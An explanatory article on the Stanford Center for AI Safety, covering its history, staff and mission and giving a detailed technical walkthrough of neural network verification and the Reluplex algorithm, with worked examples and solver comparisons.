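# The Stanford Center for AI Safety and the Verification of Autonomous Systems

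## What the Stanford Center for AI Safety is and what it means by safety

The Stanford Center for AI Safety is a research center in Stanford University's School of Engineering. Its members study how to build systems with machine-learned parts and how to check that they behave safely before people depend on them. Most of these systems have been machines that move, such as aircraft, cars and robots, though members have more recently studied language models too. The center's approach comes largely from two older disciplines, formal verification and aerospace safety. In formal verification, computer scientists prove mathematically that a chip or a program satisfies a stated property. In aerospace safety, engineers look for the ways an aircraft system can fail and estimate how often it will.

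People in both disciplines use "safe" more narrowly than people debating advanced AI, who usually worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. A verification researcher starts with a statement precise enough for a computer to check.

### How the center began

The evidence that the center dates from 2018 is rather thin. *Timeline of AI safety*, a community chronology of the field, lists it among that year's launches because the oldest archived copy of its website dates from 25 October 2018. The chronology's editors looked for a launch announcement and found none. The archived page shows only that the center existed by that date, so the professors may have adopted the name some months earlier. By March 2019 the center had some standing within the university. Stanford was then launching its Institute for Human-Centered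 Artificial Intelligence (HAI), a far larger body with 200 participating faculty from all seven schools, and Adams's *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* listed the center among the organizations HAI would work with.

In an undated membership document for companies, the Stanford Center for AI Safety described its team as four professors and their research groups. The online copy lists Anthony Corso, executive director from 2021 to 2024, as the contact, but the link on his email address still goes to Steve Eglash, who was HAI's director of research in 2019. The text is therefore probably older than the online copy.

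Clark Barrett brought expertise in automated reasoning. According to his biography in Stanford HAI's *HAI Monthly Community Building Reception* (2020), his doctoral dissertation introduced the approach to constraint solving now known as satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT. An SMT solver is software that decides whether a set of logical formulas about numbers or other structures can all be true together. At Intel, Barrett also collaborated on a theorem prover that engineers used to verify properties of microprocessors. He came to Stanford from New York University in 2016. David Dill worked on the theory of formal verification and its application to the design of real systems.

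Before joining the Stanford faculty in 2013, Mykel Kochenderfer worked on airspace modeling and collision avoidance at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. That work led to ACAS X, an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft and recommends maneuvers to avoid a midair collision. He studies decision-making under uncertainty more broadly. Dorsa Sadigh, the fourth professor, designs algorithms for robots and vehicles that interact with people. Stanford HAI's *Progress Toward Safe and Reliable AI* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car changing lanes on a crowded highway. The car edges toward the gap and observes how the other driver reacts. It completes the lane change if the driver slows down, and moves back to try again later if the driver speeds up.

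Three of the four, Barrett, Dill and Kochenderfer, had already worked together. With two others, they developed Reluplex, a 2017 algorithm for proving properties of neural networks, and tested it on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Kochenderfer's field provided a network worth verifying, and Barrett and Dill knew how to look for a proof.

The membership document divides the center's research into three topics:

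- *Formal techniques* covers writing precise specifications for systems with AI components, verifying those systems, analyzing their robustness against adversarial inputs (inputs that someone has altered slightly in order to cause an error) and generating test cases automatically.
- *Learning and control* covers safe exploration, in which a system learns by trying things without doing damage, and safe planning.
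- *Transparency* covers fairness, explanation and accountability, and also the diagnosis and repair of faulty systems.

The Stanford center is separate from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, though the two are easy to confuse. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the nonprofit became active around July or August 2022. Its *CAIS AI Safety Research* describes its focus as high-consequence, societal-scale risks and says it does not pursue research that makes a model safer only by making it more capable in general. Stanford's older documents often omit "Stanford" from the center's name, as did Adams in 2019, so a mention of "the Center for AI Safety" from before 2022 probably means the Stanford center.

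### The center in 2026

The faculty has grown a good deal. A later version of the membership document, also undated, listed fifteen professors, including a scholar of administrative law and an epidemiologist, but kept the same mission and three topics. Barrett and Kochenderfer now direct the center with Grace Gao, an aeronautics professor who works on navigation, and Kiana Jafari is executive director. Dill, now emeritus, and Sadigh remain affiliated faculty. The roster in the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People* gives some idea of what the center still emphasizes. Four of the graduate students list navigation or positioning on the Moon as their subject, and two list AI alignment.

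The Stanford Center for AI Safety's mission statement has changed more than its people have. Its older mission was to "develop rigorous techniques for building safe and trustworthy AI systems" and establish confidence in their behavior, so that society could adopt them successfully. In its *Executive Overview* (2026), written for prospective industry partners, the center instead "leads research, education, and policy" to ensure that AI systems are safe, trustworthy and beneficial for humanity. An accompanying vision statement adds alignment with human values and the aim of shaping the policies that govern AI worldwide. "Ensure" is a stronger word than "establish confidence". A research group can show that a technique works, but whether AI benefits humanity depends on many people outside Stanford. The older wording still appears on Stanford University's events site, on a page whose latest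 listed events date from September 2025.

The overview arranges research under five headings:

- autonomous and safety-critical systems
- verification, validation and assurance
- foundation model safety
- human-AI collaboration and oversight
- trustworthy AI, governance and policy

Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and giving them a separate heading is the clearest break with the original program. But the Stanford Center for AI Safety's home page lists a different set of five topics, which keeps the original three, adds governance and human-AI interaction, and has no heading for foundation models. The center seems not to have settled on one description of itself.

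The center's reasoning has changed less. The copy of its home page in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford Center for AI Safety* shows that in March 2026 the page linked to a white paper on the center's approach, which the center credits Dill with co-writing. The membership documents include a shorter statement of the argument under the heading "Philosophy", and its wording is unchanged from the early version to the 2026 overview. The center argues that AI-based systems play a growing part in manufacturing, transportation, aerospace and healthcare, and that people expect them to be reliable. Researchers understand the algorithms that train these systems quite well, but humans find it very hard to reason about the machine-learned systems that result. The center calls this unsatisfactory wherever AI components are used in safety-critical systems, and it offers verification, robustness, safe learning,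 explanation and fairness as remedies.

The argument depends on the difference between knowing a procedure and knowing its result. An engineer can follow every step by which a network learned to steer and still be unable to predict what it will do in a crosswind. The word "components" refers to learned parts of a larger machine, built by engineers who know what the machine is for. The passage does not discuss AI systems that form aims of their own, but this doesn't mean the directors dismiss the possibility. In *Clark Barrett*, a short profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, Barrett wrote that existential risk is one of the aspects of AI safety the center cares about, and that techniques for decomposing and explaining complex systems will be crucial for reducing it.

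### What counts as safe

In Stanford HAI's interview *The Evolution of Safety* (2025), Kochenderfer said that what is safe depends on the application. For aviation he gave a physical definition: "we want to avoid metal hitting metal." Robots and automated cars should likewise avoid hitting things. A chatbot should explain why striking flint makes a spark but should not explain in detail how to make a bomb. Kochenderfer called these very different kinds of consideration. He added that further consequences, such as lost jobs or changes in how people treat one another, are very hard to predict by technical means.

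The difference matters for all the center's work with proofs, because a proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. "The two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other" is a specification, but "The answer contains nothing harmful" is not one until somebody defines which strings of words are harmful, and to whom. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a workshop report, divides the work between researchers in human-AI interaction, who would work out which guarantees people want in a given setting, and formal methods researchers, who would build the tools for verifying that a system meets them. The second group cannot start until the first has produced something definite. Much of the first group's work was finished long ago for collision avoidance, but for chatbots there is barely an agreed starting point.

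In a 2019 article for Stanford HAI, written with acknowledged help from Barrett, Kochenderfer and Sadigh, Eglash said that AI in critical uses should be verifiable, reliable, robust against attack, auditable, explainable and unbiased. Eglash defined "verifiable" as "provably acting in the correct way for a range of inputs" and "reliable" as behaving as expected even for novel inputs. Reliability is the more desirable property because it isn't limited to a range of inputs, but for the same reason nobody can prove it as defined.

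### Networks, tests and proofs

A neural network is a mathematical function that passes numbers through layers of nodes to produce other numbers. Each node multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. In many networks that function is the ReLU, which returns max(0, x). It leaves a positive number unchanged, in which case the ReLU is called active, and turns a negative number into zero, in which case it is called inactive. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples, so nobody chooses them by hand, and a single weight may mean nothing to a person who reads it.

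Consider a braking controller for a car moving at one fixed speed. Its input x is the distance to an obstacle in meters, and its output b is the braking force, from 0 for none to 1 for full. Here is an invented network with three ReLU nodes:

b(x) = 1 − 2 × [ReLU(x − 13.1) − 2 × ReLU(x − 13.5) + ReLU(x − 13.9)]

The specification is that for every distance from 0 to 20 meters, b must be at least 0.8.

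An engineer tests the controller at every whole meter from 0 to 20, and all 21 tests give full braking. But at 13.5 meters, the first ReLU returns 0.4 and the other two return 0, so b = 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the car barely slows. The output falls below 0.8 everywhere between 13.2 and 13.8 meters, which is 3 percent of the range. Random tests do better than the grid, but a hundred of them would still miss the fault about one time in twenty. If the faulty stretch were a thousand times narrower and the output fell just as low, ten thousand random tests would miss it about three times in four. Real controllers also take more than one input. A grid of 21 values on each of five inputs has about four million points and still leaves gaps between them.

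Trained networks have faults of roughly this kind. A very slight change to an input can make a network fail, even though it handled similar inputs correctly.

A proof can instead cover every distance from 0 to 20 meters. As x increases, each ReLU switches on once, at 13.1, 13.5 and 13.9 meters. Between those points the network's output is a straight line, which takes its lowest value at one end of the interval, so it is enough to evaluate the network at 0, 13.1, 13.5, 13.9 and 20 meters. The values are 1, 1, 0.2, 1 and 1, and the specification fails at 13.5 meters. If the engineer retrains the network and the multiplier in front of the bracket drops from 2 to 0.4, the value at 13.5 meters becomes 0.84, the others stay at 1, and the specification holds at every distance in the range.

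This is verification, which means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a stated property for every input in a given range. A neural network verifier is a program that attempts this proof automatically. The user gives it the network and asks it to find a violation, in this case a distance between 0 and 20 at which b is below 0.8. SAT, for "satisfiable", means that the verifier has found a violation, and it usually returns that input as a counterexample. UNSAT means that no violation exists, so the property holds.

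Cutting the range into straight pieces gets harder as networks grow. Three ReLUs have eight combinations of active and inactive, and only four of these occur in the braking controller. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number, which is too many for any computer to check one at a time. Researchers have to rule out huge numbers of combinations at once or settle for approximations, and the approximations require two further terms.

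A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every query. Suppose a quick verifier bounds each ReLU in the repaired controller separately. For x from 0 to 20, the three nodes can reach at most 6.9, 6.5 and 6.1. Separate bounds don't capture the fact that all three nodes depend on the same x, so the verifier has to include the case where the first and third are at their maximum while the second is at zero. The bracket could then be as large as 13, and b as low as 1 − 0.4 × 13 = −4.2. That case can never arise, but the quick verifier can't rule it out, so it returns no answer on a property that is true. It is therefore sound but incomplete, while the five-point check is both sound and complete. A program that returned "safe" after a hundred successful random tests would be unsound, however often it was right.

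For safety work, soundness matters more than completeness. An incomplete verifier may waste an engineer's time, but an unsound one may approve a car that does not brake. Completeness is also less useful in practice than it sounds, because a complete verifier is only guaranteed to reach an answer "given enough time", which can be longer than anyone will wait. Complete verifiers often reach their time limit without an answer.

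### What a proof leaves out

The car may still hit the obstacle even though the repaired controller satisfies its specification. The specification covers only one speed and no distances beyond 20 meters. It also sets no upper limit on braking, so a controller that always braked at full force would satisfy it, even though the car would never move. An engineer could add a second requirement, such as keeping braking below 0.1 when the road is clear for 80 meters, but would first have to notice the omission.

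Other gaps lie outside the network. The proof assumes that x is the true distance, but the real controller has only its sensor's reading. The property is also open-loop, meaning it concerns one output for one input. Passengers care about a closed-loop property, which is that the car stops in time as it repeatedly measures, brakes and moves. To prove that, an engineer needs equations for the brakes, the tires and the road, and the proof holds only for a car that obeys those equations, which a real car on ice may not.

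The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes this a general objection. Formal verification deduces guarantees from fully specified rules and symbols, but the real world seldom fits such a description. The objection is correct for brakes as well as any future AI, though it is easier to address for brakes. A brake engineer can measure how much friction varies between dry and wet roads, then demand a proof that covers the whole range. The remaining gap is in measurement, and engineers have long experience narrowing such gaps. For a system that talks to millions of people about anything, it is hard even to say which quantities to measure.

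Validation is the broader work of building confidence that a system does what people need in its real setting, through testing, simulation, proof or a mix of these. A proof can contribute to validation but cannot replace it, because someone still has to check whether the specification is right and whether the model resembles the world. Kochenderfer told Stanford HAI that AI researchers concentrate on building systems and have given relatively little attention to evaluating them rigorously before deployment. He worries that people will come to depend on AI systems before anyone properly understands them. His opening keynote at the 2026 annual meeting of the Stanford Center for AI Safety was titled "How do we know it is safe?"

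The usual tool is simulation. White-box methods use knowledge of a system's internals, as the five-point check did. Black-box methods only feed the system inputs and observe what happens, so they can handle a complete vehicle whose software is far too large for a proof. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* reports on a survey of black-box methods by Corso and colleagues at Stanford and NASA, who saw reason to hope that simulation may one day give the necessary confidence but thought that work remained.

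One difficulty is the number of simulations required. Good systems fail rarely, so an engineer may run an enormous number of simulations before seeing a single failure, and it takes many failures to identify the ways a system fails and estimate how often it does. Ten thousand runs without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, and only if the simulator produces situations as often as they occur in the real world. Kochenderfer's group uses AI models to steer the search toward failures so that fewer runs are needed.

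The simulator is the harder problem. If it is too coarse, an engineer may greatly overestimate or underestimate the system's safety, and Kochenderfer concedes that there is "no hard guarantee that your model didn't miss something." Simulation can only help build a safety case, an argument from accumulated evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. He therefore wants deployment to start small, and cites the self-driving taxi company Waymo, which concentrated on a few places such as San Francisco and drove many miles there. A company can use what it learns from a limited deployment to correct its simulations, then expand gradually to other areas.

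## Reluplex: extending linear programming to prove properties of neural networks

Reluplex is an algorithm that either proves a property of a neural network with ReLU nodes or finds an input that violates it. Barrett, Dill and Kochenderfer developed it at Stanford with Guy Katz and Kyle Julian, and they presented it in 2017. The name combines "ReLU" with "simplex", the standard method of linear programming. Solving a linear program means finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities, usually those that maximize some quantity. Computers solve very large linear programs quickly, and Reluplex extends the simplex method to networks that are not quite linear.

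Earlier dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Other researchers had simplified the problem, for instance by considering a region of inputs so small that no ReLU in the network changed state. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs without such simplifications. Their networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

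### The query

The verifier takes a network, a region X of possible inputs and a property P, and must decide whether some input in X produces an output that violates P (SAT) or none does (UNSAT).

For Reluplex, the engineer must write both the region and the violation as linear constraints that all hold at once. The engineer can still check a property that could be violated in several ways by running a separate query for each. Suppose a network scores five maneuvers and advises the one with the lowest score. To prove that it never advises maneuver 1, the engineer searches for an input on which score 1 is no higher than any of the other four, which takes four inequalities in one query. To prove that it always advises maneuver 1, the engineer must rule out four violations, one for each maneuver that might score lower. This takes four queries, all of which must return UNSAT.

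The rest of the query describes the network. The weighted sums are linear equations, so only the ReLUs keep the query from being a linear program. Each ReLU is linear while it stays active or stays inactive. Fixing the state of every ReLU therefore makes the whole network a linear function and the query an ordinary linear program.

Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a toy network with one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

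y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Two ReLUs have four combinations of states. With the first active and the second inactive, x is at least 0 and y = x. With the states reversed, x is at most 0 and y = −x. The other two combinations can occur only at x = 0, where y is 0. A verifier could solve four small linear programs, one for each combination. But each additional ReLU doubles the number of combinations, so a network with n ReLUs requires up to 2ⁿ linear programs. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so no computer could solve all its linear programs one by one.

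### What an ordinary SMT solver does with this

An SMT solver divides its work between two programs. A logic engine treats each inequality as simply true or false and picks truth values that satisfy the formula. A theory solver then checks whether any numbers fit those choices.

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a small example, a formula that requires x ≥ 10 and also requires either x < 0 or y ≥ 0. The logic engine may first propose x ≥ 10 and x < 0, since it treats them as unrelated statements. The theory solver rejects this because no number satisfies both. The logic engine records the pair as forbidden and proposes x ≥ 10 and y ≥ 0 instead, which the theory solver accepts with x = 10 and y = 0.

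A ReLU fits this scheme as an either-or statement, "active or inactive". The logic engine then has to assign a state to every ReLU, and with n ReLUs it may call the theory solver once for each of the 2ⁿ combinations. Katz and colleagues report that this growth also occurs in practice, which limits the approach to very small networks. They instead had the theory solver handle the ReLUs directly. For linear arithmetic, the theory solver is usually the simplex method.

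### The simplex method

George Dantzig developed simplex in 1947. A full run first finds some solution and then improves it, but a verifier needs only the first phase, because any violation will do. The textbook uses these three inequalities:

x + y ≥ 0
−2x + y ≥ 2
−10x + y ≥ −5

Simplex begins by naming the left-hand sides s₁, s₂ and s₃. This gives three equations, such as s₁ = x + y, and three lower bounds, 0, 2 and −5. The equations together are called the *tableau*. A variable on the left of an equation is *basic*, and the *non-basic* variables on the right determine its value.

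Every variable starts at 0. All the equations hold, but s₂ is 0 and should be at least 2. The program can't simply change s₂, because s₂ depends on x and y. It therefore performs a *pivot*, which means solving the second equation for x and substituting the result into the others:

x = 0.5y − 0.5s₂
s₁ = 1.5y − 0.5s₂
s₃ = −4y + 5s₂

Now s₂ is on the right, so the program can perform an *update* and set it to 2. Recalculating the variables on the left gives x = −1, s₁ = −1 and s₃ = 10. The update fixes s₂ but leaves s₁ below its lower bound of 0. A second pivot exchanges s₁ with y, and a second update raises s₁ to 0. That gives x = −2/3 and y = 2/3, which satisfy all three inequalities.

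A pivot only rearranges equations, so it never adds or removes a solution. Repairing one bound can break another, as it did here. But if the program always chooses variables in a fixed order, it can't return to an earlier arrangement, so it must eventually stop.

Simplex can also prove that no solution exists. Suppose the inequalities are x + y ≥ 0, −x − 2y ≥ 2 and −x + y ≥ 1, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be their left-hand sides. After two pivots, the third equation is s₃ = −3s₁ − 2s₂. Since s₁ is at least 0 and s₂ is at least 2, s₃ can't exceed −4. The third inequality requires s₃ to be at least 1, so simplex returns UNSAT. This can be checked by hand, since adding three times the first inequality, twice the second and the third gives the contradiction 0 ≥ 5.

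### Broken ReLUs and how to repair them

Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables. The *backward* variable b holds the weighted sum from the previous layer, and the *forward* variable f holds the value passed to the next layer. They should satisfy f = max(0, b), but the tableau does not contain this equation. Simplex therefore treats b and f as separate variables and requires only that f be at least 0.

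Simplex already tolerates variables that are temporarily outside their bounds. The central idea of Reluplex is to tolerate broken ReLUs in the same way, and the search goes as follows:

1. Run simplex until every variable is within its bounds. If simplex proves this impossible, there is no violation to find, because the ReLU constraints could only have made the problem harder.
2. Check every ReLU pair. If f = max(0, b) for all of them, answer SAT and return the input.
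3. Otherwise pick a broken pair and repair it, either by changing b to match f or by changing f to match b. The variable must be non-basic, so this may take a pivot first. Then go back to step 1.
4. If the same pair has needed repair too many times, split the problem into two, one with that ReLU active and one with it inactive, and search each separately.

In the experiments, the program split a ReLU after five repairs or repair pivots on that ReLU's pair of variables. Katz and colleagues chose five because it worked well in trials. The number affects how fast the search runs but not whether its answer is correct. *DeepSafe* (2017), which used Reluplex as its verifier, describes the method as handling linear constraints eagerly and ReLUs lazily.

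### The toy network, step by step

Katz and colleagues ask whether the toy network has an input between 0 and 1 whose output lies between 0.5 and 1. They say the network's output always equals its input, but their printed equations give |x|, perhaps because of a missing minus sign. The example still works because x and |x| are equal when x is between 0 and 1.

With the ReLUs written as pairs, the network is b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. To put these in the tableau, the program introduces three auxiliary variables and requires each of them to be exactly 0:

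a₁ = b₁ − x
a₂ = b₂ + x
a₃ = y − f₁ − f₂

| Step | x | y | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| 1. Set y to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ is not 0 |
| 2. Pivot a₃ with f₁, set a₃ to 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | b₁ and f₁ disagree |
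| 3. Set b₁ to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | a₁ is not 0 |
| 4. Pivot a₁ with x, set a₁ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | a₂ is not 0 |
| 5. Pivot a₂ with b₂, set a₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The answer is SAT, with the input 0.5. After step 2 every variable was within its bounds, so simplex alone would have stopped there and returned an invalid solution in which the first ReLU turned 0 into 0.5. Reluplex repaired that pair and continued. It never had to choose a state for either ReLU, whereas a solver that enumerated cases would have started by choosing both.

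The run depends on a lucky choice at step 2, where the program could also have exchanged a₃ with f₂. Then f₂ is 0.5 and b₂ is 0, so the second ReLU needs repair. If the program raises b₂ to 0.5, x must be −0.5, because b₂ = −x. That is outside the permitted range, so simplex moves b₂ back to 0. The pair disagrees as before, and a program that always made the same repair would go on forever.

Step 4 of the search handles such loops. After five repairs, the program splits the second ReLU into two cases. If the ReLU is active, b₂ is at least 0, so x can only be 0. The output is then also 0, so this half is UNSAT. If the ReLU is inactive, f₂ is 0, so f₁ has to supply the 0.5, and the search proceeds as in the table. The whole query is SAT if either half is SAT.

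### Tightening bounds

The program could have avoided that loop through bound tightening, which means working out beforehand which values each variable can take. If x is between 0 and 1, b₂ is between −1 and 0, so the second ReLU always outputs 0 and needs no repair or split. For each equation in the tableau, the program uses the extreme values of the variables on the right to calculate limits for the variable on the left. Each new limit may tighten others. If a ReLU's backward variable is always positive or always negative within its limits, the program fixes the ReLU's state without a split.

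Sometimes the bounds alone settle a query. If the required output is still between 0.5 and 1 but the input is restricted to between 0 and 0.4, then b₁ and f₁ are at most 0.4, f₂ is 0, and y = f₁ + f₂ is at most 0.4. The query requires y to be at least 0.5, so its lower bound is above its upper bound, and the program returns UNSAT before repairing anything.

If the input instead ranges from −0.4 to 0.4, the true output still never exceeds 0.4, but each ReLU can reach 0.4 at one end of the range. Bounding f₁ and f₂ separately ignores their shared input, as it did for the braking controller, so the bounds add up to 0.8. Splitting on the first ReLU helps here. If it is active, x is at least 0, so the second ReLU outputs 0 and y is at most 0.4. If it is inactive, it outputs 0 and the second contributes at most 0.4. Both cases end in a contradiction, so the answer is UNSAT.

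In this example, one split decided the state of both ReLUs. Katz and colleagues saw the same effect in an ACAS Xu network, where bound tightening often fixed all the other ReLUs after splits on about 10 percent of them. Simplex programs usually tighten bounds sparingly, but Katz and colleagues considered more frequent tightening worth the extra computation. Their program tightened the bounds of one variable after every pivot and those of the whole tableau every few thousand pivots. Still, 10 percent of the network's 300 ReLUs is 30, which gives 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations of states, so the search also needs ways to discard many combinations at once.

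### Conflict analysis

Suppose the program has made eight nested splits and finds a variable whose lower bound exceeds its upper bound. If this contradiction already followed from the fifth split, the other halves of splits six, seven and eight would lead to it too. The program can therefore undo all three at once and go straight to the other half of the fifth, instead of undoing only the eighth and trying its other half.

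SAT and SMT solvers had used this technique, called conflict analysis, for many years, and it is one reason they can handle formulas with an enormous number of cases. Reluplex could use it too because Katz and colleagues had designed the algorithm as a theory solver that fits inside an SMT solver. The SMT solver manages the splits and records which ones led to which contradictions.

### Why an UNSAT answer is a proof

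A user can easily check a SAT answer by running the network on the input that the verifier returns and looking at the output. An UNSAT answer depends on the whole search, so Katz and colleagues proved that the rules of Reluplex are sound.

They suppose that a violation exists, with a particular value for every variable, and follow it through the search. Pivots leave the set of solutions unchanged, and updates alter only the program's current guess. Bound tightening removes only values that no solution can have, so it can't remove the violation's values. A split keeps the violation in one of its two halves, because the ReLU must be in one state or the other. At least one branch therefore always contains the violation, and that branch can't end in a contradiction. If every branch does end in a contradiction, no violation exists.

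The algorithm is also complete, because in the worst case it splits every ReLU, which leaves ordinary linear programs that simplex can solve. Both results apply to the algorithm in theory, but the implementation used rounded floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues said its soundness was not strictly guaranteed.

### How hard the problem is

Katz and colleagues also argued that the verification problem is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them, and such an algorithm for one would yield polynomial-time algorithms for all the others.

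The standard way to show that a new problem is this hard is to translate an old one into it. Katz and colleagues used 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which contains three variables or negated variables, and the task is to choose true or false for every variable so that each clause has at least one true entry. To turn a formula into a network, give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A negated variable becomes 1 − x. A clause with entries p, q and r becomes

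1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

This equals 0 if all three entries are 0. If one or more entries are 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is exactly 1. A final node adds up the results for the clauses. For a formula with n clauses, the output equals n only if every clause is true. A verifier that could quickly decide whether any input gives the output n could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Network inputs are real numbers, so an input can still be 0.5. The 2017 paper adds a small extra network for each input to force it close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022) pointed out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that this does not work, because every value between 0 and 1 passes the test for the small tolerances involved. This matters for the proof. For example, no truth value of x satisfies both "x or x or x" and "not x or not x or not x", but with x = 0.5 the entries of each clause add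 up to 1.5, and the network counts both clauses as true.

Sälzer and Lange repair the construction by computing ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ and requiring the result to be 0. The two ReLUs sum to the distance from x to ½, so only 0 and 1 qualify. They also found a gap in the other half of the proof, which must show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues proposed to guess a violating input and run the network on it, but didn't show that whenever a violating input exists, there is one of manageable length. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of every ReLU and solve the linear program that remains. The journal version of *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) corrects the construction for the inputs but doesn't close the gap about the length of the guess. The theorem is true, and neither flaw affects the algorithm.

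For an engineer, NP-hardness means only that any complete verifier will be impractically slow on some networks, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. Simplifying the networks doesn't help much, since Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. They also showed that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, but their method may still have to try every combination of ReLU states. With a limit of 300, the running time would include a factor of 2³⁰⁰.

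The networks in the proof encode logic puzzles, so the proof does not show how long a given trained network will take to verify. A network that has learned to steer an aircraft may be far easier. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how much the difficulty varies by checking whether slight changes to an image of a handwritten digit could alter a network's answer. Two of their networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs each, but were trained differently. One took 3.5 seconds per image on average and the other 136 seconds. In the faster network, about 121 ReLUs per image could be in either state, compared with 546 in the slower one. The number of these undecided ReLUs predicted the running time much better than the total number did.

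Tjeng and colleagues also verified a network with 107,496 ReLUs, and their program reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31 percent of the images. The changes to each image were very small, which kept most ReLUs in one state. The network also misclassified 73 percent of ordinary test images, so its size alone is not much of an achievement.

### Comparison with existing solvers

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five existing solvers. Four were SMT solvers: CVC4 (which Barrett had helped develop), Z3, Yices and MathSat. The fifth was Gurobi, a commercial program for linear and mixed-integer programming. In a mixed-integer program, some variables must be whole numbers, so a variable that is either 0 or 1 can represent the state of a ReLU.

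The team chose two ACAS Xu networks arbitrarily and wrote eight queries, each to check whether a particular output could reach a particular value. In all eight cases it could. Every solver had four hours per query.

| Solver | Queries solved, out of 8 | Time for each solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second each |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
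| CVC4 | 0 | none |
| Z3 | 0 | none |

Katz and colleagues attributed the SMT solvers' poor results to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic, which is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic. According to its logs, Gurobi finished almost immediately whenever it could avoid splitting into cases, and otherwise ran out of time.

The comparison supports the main claim that solvers with no special treatment of ReLUs failed on networks of this size. However, the test was small, and all eight queries were satisfiable, so it measured how quickly the solvers find a satisfying input, not how quickly they prove that none exists. A proof has to rule out every branch, while a search for a violation can stop at the first one it finds. The evidence that Reluplex can also prove properties comes from ten separate tests on the ACAS Xu networks.

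The result for Gurobi is weaker evidence about mixed-integer programming than it seems, because performance depends heavily on how the engineer encodes the ReLU. Katz and colleagues used a variable s, which is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive, and constraints equivalent to f ≤ M × s and f ≤ b + M × (1 − s), where M is a very large constant. These constraints are correct when s is 0 or 1, but a mixed-integer solver usually begins by letting s take fractional values to get a quick estimate of what is possible. If M is 1,000 and s is 0.5, f can be about 500 even when b is 0, so the estimate rules out almost nothing and the solver has to consider s = 0 and s = 1 separately.

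Tjeng and colleagues replaced M with the tightest lower and upper bounds they could compute for each ReLU. On the toy network with inputs from −0.4 to 0.4, M becomes 0.4. Adding the two constraints eliminates s and gives f ≤ (b + 0.4)/2. Since b₁ = x and b₂ = −x, the two forward variables sum to at most (x + 0.4)/2 + (−x + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. This bound is enough to answer the query without any split, whereas simple bounds gave 0.8.

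When Tjeng and colleagues replaced the separate lower and upper bounds with one larger constant, the average time per image on one network rose from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds. With all their improvements, their verifier was a hundred to a thousand times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change to a digit that makes a network misclassify it. They took the Reluplex times from another group's paper, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but a difference in computers is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

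In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) explain why this happened. They show that Reluplex belongs to an old family of algorithms called branch and bound, which repeatedly divide a problem and discard any part whose bounds rule out a solution. Its bounds are quite weak for that family. For an undecided ReLU, it requires only that f be at least 0, at least b and no more than its highest possible value, which is the loose estimate that gave 0.8 on the toy network. Planet, another verifier from 2017, already used the tighter constraint. Reluplex partly compensates by repairing ReLUs, which can reveal a violation early, and by first splitting the ReLUs that have caused the most trouble. Bunel and colleagues built verifiers with better bounds and better choices of what to split, and in some cases these ran almost a hundred times faster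 than earlier methods.

### The 2024 CAV Award

The main conference in the field, the International Conference on Computer-Aided Verification (CAV), gives an annual award for fundamental contributions that are at least five years old. The 2024 award went to Barrett, Dill, Julian, Katz and Kochenderfer "for developing the Reluplex algorithm". The citation credits them with successfully applying computer-aided verification to "real-world deep neural networks", which slightly overstates what an early prototype achieved. Barrett and Dill had also shared the 2021 award, which went to 21 founders of SMT solving.

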